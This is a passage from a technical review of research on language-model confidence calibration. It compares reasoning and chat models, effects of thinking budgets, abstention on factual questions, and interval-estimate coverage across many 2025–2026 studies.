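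| R1-Distill-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

Calibration on science and logic followed the same pattern as on AIME. At 32 billion parameters, ECE on GPQA-Diamond fell from 0.411 for the chat model to 0.217 after distillation and 0.174 after reinforcement learning. On LiveBench it fell from 0.472 to 0.152 and then 0.074. The FreshQA results were closer to those on SimpleQA, with ECE rising from 0.438 to 0.483 after distillation and then falling to 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Only DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated than its chat counterpart on both factual and reasoning questions.

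### How much of the gain on mathematics comes from accuracy

The chat models solved about a tenth of the AIME problems and the distilled models about half or more, so their ECE would have fallen a long way even if their confidence had stayed the same. The published figures are enough to estimate the size of this effect. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence. If some bins are underconfident, the sum is an upper limit. Applied to AIME, this splits each change in ECE into a change in accuracy and a change in confidence:

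| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Change in implied confidence | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B to R1-Distill-14B | +0.354 | −0.064 | −0.418 |
| R1-Distill-14B to DeepCoder-14B | +0.110 | −0.010 | −0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill-32B | +0.560 | +0.048 | −0.512 |
| R1-Distill-32B to Skywork-32B | −0.144 | −0.201 | −0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | +0.450 | +0.016 | −0.434 |

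Most of the improvement in ECE therefore comes from higher accuracy. R1-Distill-32B was, if anything, slightly more confident than the chat model, and its ECE fell because it solved far more problems. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 14-billion-parameter model's confidence, which went from about 0.81 to about 0.80, but raised its accuracy by 11 points.

Skywork-32B is the exception, as its implied confidence fell from about 0.90 to 0.70, which more than offset a drop in accuracy. The lower accuracy is surprising in a model with extra training on mathematics, and some of the drop may be noise because there were only 60 distinct problems. But Skywork's implied confidence was also about 3 points lower than the distilled model's on both science sets, where its accuracy was slightly higher. DeepCoder showed no such change, so reinforcement learning does not always lower a model's implied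 confidence.

AUROC gives better evidence than ECE that something besides accuracy improved. On AIME, it rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and then 0.928 at 32 billion parameters, so the reasoning models' confidence separated solved from unsolved problems much better. On SimpleQA, it stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 for all six Qwen-based models. AUROC shows the contrast between mathematics and factual recall more clearly because ECE is also affected by the large difference in accuracy.

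Relative to chance, distillation made confidence more useful for picking out wrong answers on AIME at 32 billion parameters, which agrees with the distilled model's higher AUROC. Zeng and colleagues instead report that confidence became less useful for this as a side effect of distillation, because the area under a precision-recall curve for wrong answers fell from 0.959 to 0.753. But the chance level of that metric is the share of answers that are wrong, which fell from 90% to 34%.

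Calibration also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for confidence in a second turn, after the model had answered, the chat model's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289. The distilled model's fell only from 0.240 to 0.193, so the gap between them shrank from 0.512 to 0.096. The chat model can evidently recognise many of its failures on AIME when it can review its solution. A reasoning model may do some of this review inside its trace.

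### Unattempted factual questions

The SimpleQA figures have a different problem. The researchers computed ECE only on attempted questions, and chat models often declined to answer. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unattempted across SimpleQA and FreshQA, compared with 76 for the distilled model and 63 for Skywork-32B. The chat model's score therefore excludes many questions it could not answer, while the reasoning models were scored on nearly all of the questions. This could give a chat model a lower ECE even if its confidence on any given question was no better.

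To reduce this problem, Zeng and colleagues also compared models on the questions that both the chat model and the reasoning models of the same size had attempted. The last column is again the sum of accuracy and ECE.

| Model | Unattempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (chat) | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 | 0.80 |
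| DeepCoder-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 0.82 |
| Skywork-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 0.66 |

Selection explains only part of the difference. At 32 billion parameters, the chat and distilled models were equally accurate on the shared questions, but the distilled model was about 5 points more confident. Skywork-32B was almost level with the chat model. At 14 billion parameters, both reasoning models did clearly worse. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than V3 because it was both more accurate and less confident.

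Of the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, R1-Distill-32B got 3.7% right, with an implied confidence of about 0.75, not much below its 0.82 on the shared questions. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% right, with an implied confidence of about 0.49, well below its 0.66 on the shared questions. DeepSeek-R1 would usually have done better to decline these questions, but its lower confidence gave some warning that its answers were unreliable.

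However, R1's advantage on facts depends on the prompt. With the second-turn prompt, its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, worse than V3's 0.500. This result is an exception to the paper's statement that large reasoning models are consistently better calibrated on facts.

One possible reason the distilled models abstain less is that they start from pretrained models and never went through the training that teaches chat models to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two models distilled from chat models. OpenThinker2-32B left only 43 questions unattempted, and a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model left 78, compared with 1,107 for its chat counterpart. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces therefore seems to remove the chat model's existing tendency to decline questions.

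The paper's suggestion that the models lost the ability to recognise what they don't know is less certain. The prompt asked for a "best guess" and didn't offer the option to abstain, so a model that always answers is arguably following its instructions more closely. Reasoning training also doesn't always make models less willing to abstain. In earlier OpenAI tests cited in the paper, the reasoning model o1 declined more factual questions than the chat model GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

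*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence reflected commitment to an answer more than correctness in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, on SimpleQA and three other datasets. Training that makes a model commit to answers more often could therefore raise its stated confidence without adding any knowledge.

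### Longer thinking on knowledge questions

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long a model thinks without changing its weights. They tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". The study's main measures are accuracy and the hallucination ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. An abstention counts as neither a correct answer nor a hallucination. The study did not measure stated confidence.

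Longer thinking rarely made the models more accurate. On SimpleQA, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Meanwhile, the hallucination ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the new errors, including 95% of those gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA, came from questions that the model had previously declined. GPT-5-mini's prompt had no instruction to abstain, because the usual prompt made it decline more than 80% of questions. It still left over a third of SimpleQA unanswered at low effort, so it too had many abstentions that could turn into wrong answers.

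By contrast, the hallucination ratios of Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell with longer thinking, again mostly because of a change in how often they abstained. On SimpleQA, 88.8% of the errors that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B avoided became abstentions rather than correct answers. The same model declined only 102 questions when Zeng and colleagues asked for its best guess. It can decline when the prompt offers that option, which is another reason to read those counts as a measure of its tendency to decline more than of its ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

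Zhao and colleagues also looked at traces from gpt-oss-20b. When the model tried to recall the year in which AAAI, an association for AI research, had recognised a researcher, it gave up at low effort. At high effort it tentatively guessed 2005, added invented details about a CV and a website, and ended up "fairly sure". Wrong answers generally appeared earlier in longer traces, 17% of the way through at high effort compared with 46% at low effort, and then recurred more often. The researchers call this confirmation bias. An early guess leaves more room for later text to support it, though they did not test whether removing that text would change the answer.

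A model can still do better on factual questions with some thinking than with none. Going from minimal thinking to about 480 reasoning tokens raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4% and lowered its hallucination ratio from 24.5% to 14.9%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed below 4%, but its hallucination ratio fell from 77.1% to 30.0% because it declined to answer far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions correctly but also made more errors. The first few hundred tokens often help, while the next few thousand mostly change how often the model attempts an answer.

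### Checking a derivation and recalling a fact

The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, so a model can check its solution by substituting it back into the equation or solving the problem a second way, and a mismatch is evidence of a mistake. If a model never learned the date of an obscure award, it cannot work the date out from the question. However long it thinks, it can check a guess only against the same memory that produced it.

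Zhao and colleagues make this argument formally. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, with $m$ equally likely candidates, and let $\hat{p}$ be the trained model. However long the model thinks, its final answer $\hat{R}$ depends on $A$ only through what training stored in $\hat{p}$. Thinking therefore cannot increase the mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

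$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c).$$

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$P(\hat{R}\neq A\mid c) \ge 1-\frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

If a question asks for a person's birthday and the model stores nothing about it, then $I=0$ and $m=365$, and the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. If the model abstains less often but its accuracy cannot rise, its errors must increase. The reduction in abstention with longer thinking is an observation, which the theorem doesn't predict.

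More thinking can reduce hallucination when the model has a source of new information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, more thinking with a search tool raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than 10 points.

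The argument applies only to facts the model has not stored, and two studies from 2026 suggest such facts are a minority in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it, without thinking, when given the text that originally preceded it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of those that were not stored.

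Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how this recovery works. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but named him correctly after listing the earlier kings. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to recall. Extra computation also helps by itself. When the researchers replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

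But the related facts may be invented. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct intermediate facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. Stated confidence depends on the content of the trace, so a false supporting fact would probably raise it as much as a true one. Without search, the model often can't tell the two apart.

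### Why the results on TriviaQA look better

Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The distilled model had a lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.042 against 0.129) but a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623). The most obvious difference between the two benchmarks is difficulty, since both models answered more than 70% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 5–7% of SimpleQA questions.

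*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* shows how much difficulty affects calibration within one reasoning model. These are its results for Qwen3-14B on four factual sets, with an added column for implied confidence, which is approximate because the model did not always state its confidence.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.91 |
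| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.88 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.73 |

Accuracy fell by 66 points from the easiest set to the hardest, but confidence fell by only about 18. A model like this will look fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA and badly calibrated on SimpleQA. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose stated confidence was rarely below 55% on TriviaQA, would have the same problem if its confidence stayed in that range on harder questions.

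The difficulty of SimpleQA explains the high ECE better than it explains why the distilled model did worse than the chat model. Two other differences between the studies could explain that gap. Most of the distilled model's ECE advantage on TriviaQA depended on the labelled confidence classes, which Zeng and colleagues did not use. Yoon and colleagues also scored all models on the same questions, whereas the chat model in the SimpleQA test could improve its score by declining to answer.

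The two studies agree more closely on ranking. On FreshQA, AUROC rose from 0.732 for the chat model to 0.769 for the distilled model and 0.789 for Skywork-32B, even though ECE did not improve. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models kept their AUROC advantage when the confidence format changed. Reasoning training may therefore help a model rank its factual answers, at least on questions of moderate difficulty, without making its stated percentages more accurate. Nobody has yet tested the same model pairs on both easy and hard facts with a single prompt and abstention rule.

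### Newer models

Results from 2026 also suggest that difficulty affects ECE more than subject does. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely their answers were to be right. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.194 on TriviaQA and 0.315 on questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange, the opposite order from the 2025 study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better calibrated on both, at 0.077 and 0.108, and the difference between its two scores was within the margin of error. But both models had a higher AUROC on mathematics than on TriviaQA, 0.751 against 0.606 for GPT-5.4. Kale left the reasoning settings at their defaults, so the study does not show what extended thinking contributed.

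Current models' confidence is usually accurate on mathematics that is easy for them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this for nearly all of 15 models on 50 calculation problems. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident when it had to recall specific words from well-known books. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested much harder mathematics by having ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled. Choosing problems by predicted chance of success favours those where the prediction is too high, so the result probably overstates the model's overconfidence on open problems in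 general.

On factual questions, many newer models still guess instead of abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 specialist questions and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about half of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest.

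Other models often decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined between 49% and 56% of questions. Models that decline also miss some questions they could have answered. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compared leading models on SimpleQA-Verified and found none that answered a large share of the questions with few errors. Most answered a large share but made many errors, while the more cautious ones declined some questions they could have answered correctly.

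*Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic-centric models, shows that models can think at length and still abstain. With high-effort thinking on SimpleQA-Verified, in both English and Arabic, all six Jais 3 models mostly declined to answer when they could not give the right answer. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three leading commercial ones, nearly always guessed instead.

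## How longer thinking budgets change confidence

Testing whether a single model becomes better calibrated when it thinks for longer requires an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the thinking budget. This question is separate from whether reasoning models are better calibrated than chat models.

A difference in calibration between two models may come from their training rather than their thinking budgets. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and concluded that enhanced reasoning hurts calibration. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high effort setting had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), 0.395, and wrote about 26 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best ECE, 0.120. But the two models come from different companies and had different training, so isolating the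 effect of the extra tokens would require running GPT-5.2 again at a lower effort setting.

For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, a change of budget changes ECE by

$$\Delta \mathrm{ECE} = \Delta \mathrm{confidence} - \Delta \mathrm{accuracy}.$$

Longer thinking can therefore make a model more confident and better calibrated at the same time, as long as accuracy rises faster than confidence.

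### Three effort levels on five benchmarks

Mei and colleagues at Princeton tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five benchmarks. They could not control the number of reasoning tokens well enough in DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so they varied the budget only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Most of the budget results are averages over these two models at low, medium and high effort.

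In the abstract, Mei and colleagues write that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". In the results, they report that deeper reasoning on average brought higher accuracy and better calibration. The benchmarks differed:

- On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated intermediate steps, accuracy was already fairly high and neither measure changed much.
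- On SimpleQA, the hard factual questions, accuracy had levelled off. It rose slightly with more effort, while ECE rose by much more.

If the GPQA figures are percentage points, average confidence on that benchmark rose by about 5 points, roughly half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, confidence must have risen by more than ECE did, because accuracy also rose a little. So the models became more confident on both benchmarks, but calibration improved only on GPQA, where accuracy rose more than confidence. This fits the contrast between working out an answer and recalling a fact.

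In the pooled results for all five benchmarks, however, a larger share of answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100% with more effort, and answers in the 90–95% range were right less often. A user who accepted only answers above 90% would have received more of them at high effort, but they would have been less reliable.

The budgets also covered slightly different sets of answers, because the models more often failed to give their answer in the requested format at higher effort. This was especially common on GPQA, where traces are full of equations. The difference probably matters little, since all four models completed more than 97% of questions in the main tests.

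### Questions answered wrongly at every budget

The strongest support for the abstract's claim comes from questions that a model got wrong at low, medium and high effort. On these questions, Mei and colleagues found that ECE rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They interpret this as deeper reasoning reinforcing a misguided line of thought, and compare it to Shynkaruk and Thompson's (2006) finding that people grow more confident when they have more time to think, even if their answers stay the same.

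But ECE has an unusual meaning on this subset. Accuracy is zero in every bin by construction, so the formula reduces to average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong, and Claude became 2 points more confident. This is unwelcome, but it does not show that calibration got worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some confidence in answers that turn out wrong, so it will look overconfident if only those answers are counted.

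Suppose that a model answers half of a set of questions correctly at low effort and gives 50% confidence each time. At high effort, it answers 60% correctly and gives 60% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated at both settings, but on the questions it got wrong both times, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

Mei and colleagues report only the persistent errors. A fuller test would also include the questions that the model got right at every budget. If confidence rose more on those questions than on the errors, longer thinking would make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how ECE changed.

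Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, looked at right and wrong answers together. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and a similar model, s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 at budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 100. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and at the limit they forced it to answer. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its three-digit answer, instead of using stated confidence.

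R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the thinking budget, even as it solved more problems. The researchers conclude that extra compute can help models tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones. To show the practical value, they scored the models with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. Both models scored much higher when they answered only if their confidence was above 0.95 than when they answered every question.

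At high confidence thresholds, a larger thinking budget sometimes lowered the accuracy of the answers that met the threshold. Jurayj and colleagues point out that the model was also answering more questions, so its overall performance had not necessarily declined. But the drop matters for calibration, because confidence above 0.95 had become a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Mei and colleagues found the same pattern for stated confidence in the 90–95% range. The AIME result could easily depend on a few problems, since there were only 30.

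### Using extra tokens to criticise the trace

A model can also use extra compute to look for mistakes in an answer it has already given. Mei and colleagues tested this by passing the finished trace and answer to a fresh instance of the same model, in a new session. The second instance could not change the answer and only gave a new confidence in it. The researchers tried three prompts:

1. A neutral prompt asked for a confidence in the answer, given the trace and the original confidence.
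2. A critical prompt asked the model to find flaws in the trace first.
3. A second critical prompt did the same but left out the original confidence.

The test covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The neutral prompt slightly raised average expected calibration error (ECE). Both critical prompts lowered it, with the largest drop on SimpleQA, although the one that omitted the original confidence slightly raised ECE on StrategyQA.

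In one SimpleQA example, a model had to name the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, reasoning from Serra's age and early career. The correct answer was 1969. The critic noted that the trace relied on "inexact biographical guesses", and confidence fell to 20%.

The averages combine opposite effects. Criticism improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers given with 90–95% confidence. On a GPQA chemistry question that both models got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% after a prompt to find flaws. Claude's rose from 90% to 95%, and the second instance wrote that it could find no significant flaws. Mei and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference but suggest that undisclosed details of how Claude works may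 be responsible.

The other two models may have improved without the critics finding real errors, because asking for flaws tends to lower confidence in any answer, right or wrong. On SimpleQA, where every model was overconfident and less than 40% accurate, lowering confidence uniformly would reduce ECE. The slight increase in ECE on the easier StrategyQA fits this explanation. AUROC would show whether the critics lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, but the study measured only calibration errors.

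### Predicting experts' confidence

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied the budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash much more finely, from 0 to 24,576 thinking tokens. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a confidence level to many of the statements in its reports, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The researchers hid this level on 300 statements and had the model predict whether it was low, medium, high or very high.

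They scored these labels from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident if its average prediction was above the experts' average. Overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at a budget of 384 tokens. They repeated the test with classifications from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which range from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". On these, overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

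In this experiment, the model predicted how confident experts were in a scientific statement. The researchers never asked how confident the model was in its own answer. If IPCC authors had medium confidence in a statement about rainfall and the model predicted "high", that counted towards overconfidence, even if the model would have given its prediction only a 40% chance of being right. A model could make this mistake often and still be well calibrated about its own accuracy.

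The result suggests that thinking led Gemini to treat scientific claims as better established than experts do. The same tendency might raise a model's confidence in its own answers, but that needs a separate test. Later papers don't always make this distinction. For example, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that extended reasoning worsens confidence calibration.

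The study also provides less evidence about long thinking than its range of budgets suggests. The increases that Lacombe and colleagues quote cover only budgets up to 384 tokens, less than 2% of the largest budget. These increases mostly compare no thinking with a short trace.

Accuracy on the IPCC statements also varied unevenly with the thinking budget. It was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64–192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The early gain was ten statements out of 300 and could be chance, but the later fall was 28 statements and is less likely to be. On the IARC set, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think, and ended at 62.2%.

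Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the IPCC statements to 88.3%, which the researchers take as evidence that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. But the IPCC reports are public and print the confidence level after each statement, so the model may have looked up the answers.

### The lock-in explanation

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism by which longer thinking could cause overconfidence. They call it hypothesis lock-in, and it has three steps:

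1. The model settles on a first hypothesis $h_0$ early in its trace.
2. It generates each later token conditioned on $h_0$ and on everything written since, so the text increasingly supports $h_0$.
3. The model states a confidence that reflects how consistently the trace supports its answer.

Under this model, confidence $c(B)$ grows with the budget $B$. Accuracy does not, because the answer is right only if the first hypothesis was the correct answer $a^*$. Overconfidence is therefore

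$$c(B) - P(h_0 = a^*),$$

and it rises with every increase in the budget.

The third step has some support. When Yoon and colleagues edited a trace to keep only the text that supported the final answer, stated confidence became much less calibrated. The weak point is the assumption that the model never revises its first hypothesis, $h_0$. Hiremath and Hiremath expect ECE to follow a U-shape, falling as reasoning corrects surface errors and then rising as the model commits to a hypothesis. But if the first hypothesis is final, reasoning cannot correct anything, so their theory cannot explain the initial fall. They acknowledge that real models can change course.

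The experiment is weak evidence for the theory. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, on 47 trick questions and varied the budget through prompts, from "Answer directly" to an instruction to explore several approaches and check the work. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence, including some from a larger model tested only without reasoning. ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. It fell from light to heavy budgets, whereas the theory predicts a rise.

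The ECE values also cannot be right if they describe the same responses as the other results. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\overline{\mathrm{acc}} - \overline{\mathrm{conf}}\bigr|.$$

Yet the reported gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 0.493 with no reasoning to 0.245 with heavy reasoning, and each value was far above the corresponding ECE. The gaps imply that average confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 at every budget, while accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%. On these figures, more reasoning reduced overconfidence, though not steadily, and the model did not keep its first hypothesis on every question.

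*First Try Matters* (2025) located the first candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models and checked whether later reflection changed it. Most reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

This supports a weaker form of lock-in, which starts only once the model has a complete candidate answer. The first candidate came much earlier in the trace on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, than on harder ones. On a hard problem, a larger budget can therefore raise accuracy by giving the model time to reach a good first answer, but tokens after that point mostly confirm the answer.

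The weaker form could explain why Mei and colleagues found opposite results on GPQA and SimpleQA. A model needs many steps to reach a candidate answer to a science problem but can guess a date almost immediately. The weaker form also fits the early wrong guesses that Zhao and colleagues saw in long traces, and Yoon and colleagues' finding that adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration. Testing it directly would require tracking stated confidence before and after the first candidate answer as the budget grows.

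### Larger budget sweeps on newer models

Two studies from April 2026 varied the effort level of newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In both, the models gave numerical estimates with an interval, such as a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a model's 90% intervals have only 70% coverage, they are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

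Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, built a set of 1,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. For the effort comparison, the models received background information but could not search. They were also scored on a combination of width and accuracy. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all on a logarithmic scale, the score at 90% confidence is

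$$(u - l) + 20\,\max(l - y,\, 0) + 20\,\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

Lower scores are better. A model cannot improve its score just by giving very wide intervals, because the first term penalises width.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Coverage, medium | Coverage, high | Score, low effort | Score, medium | Score, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 6.97 | 7.42 |
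| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 8.12 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% | 8.62 | – | 8.29 |

Three of the four models had better coverage at high effort than at low effort, and their scores improved too, so they had not simply widened their intervals. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Even with all 1,000 questions, each coverage figure would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the 7-point gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than noise. Every model was overconfident at every setting.

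The same benchmark shows why researchers need to set the budget themselves. In a separate test, Qin and Andriushchenko let models search a news archive for as many rounds as they wanted. Coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round and 65% when it took five. The models probably took more rounds on harder questions, so the drop may not mean that longer deliberation reduced coverage. Any study that compares long and short traces at a single setting has the same problem.

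Hobor and colleagues at the University of Zagreb asked nine reasoning models, at up to three effort levels, to estimate 400 population statistics with 95% intervals. One example was the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Pooled over the nine models, coverage did not change significantly with effort ($p = 0.25$).

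The intervals became significantly wider relative to the estimates, which suggests that longer thinking does not always make models more confident. But coverage did not improve significantly, so the wider intervals did little for calibration.

Missing answers complicate the pooled result. DeepSeek-Reasoner answered every question at high effort but gave no valid answer to 88.8% of them at low effort, because it used up its 2,000 thinking tokens first. Gemini 3 Pro's share of invalid answers fell from 21.5% at low effort to zero at high effort. Hobor and colleagues found that the questions these models answered at low effort tended to be easier, which makes higher effort look worse than it is. Missing answers affect Claude Opus 4.5 much less, since it answered about 98% of questions at every level. Extra thinking hardly improved its estimates, with median error falling from 23.6% at low effort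 to 22.9% at high effort.

The choice of model mattered far more than effort. Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A statistical correction also helped far more than additional thinking. The researchers used 30% of the answers to work out how much wider the intervals needed to be, then widened the rest accordingly, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

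In *OpenEstimate*, an earlier benchmark (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), models expressed their beliefs about 178 statistics on health, jobs and company finance as probability distributions. According to Hobor and colleagues' summary, reasoning effort also had little effect on the results.

The two 2026 studies may differ because their models had different amounts of information to reason about. A forecaster with background information can use more thinking time to consider trends and possible surprises, while a model estimating an obscure survey result from memory has much less to reason about. The contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA fits this explanation, although no study has yet varied both the thinking budget and the available information for the same set of numerical questions.

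## Confidence before and after solving a problem

Changing the thinking budget compares a shorter attempt with a longer one. Researchers can also test what solving a problem adds by asking one model for its confidence twice, first when it has seen only the question and again after it has written an answer. The first number is the model's estimate of how likely it is to solve the problem, and the second is its estimate of how likely that particular answer is to be right.

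Kadavath and colleagues made this distinction in 2022. They trained models to predict P(IK) ("I know"), the probability of answering a question correctly. They also asked models for P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct. Later papers often borrow terms from psychology and call the initial estimate a "feeling of knowing" and the final one a "judgement of learning".

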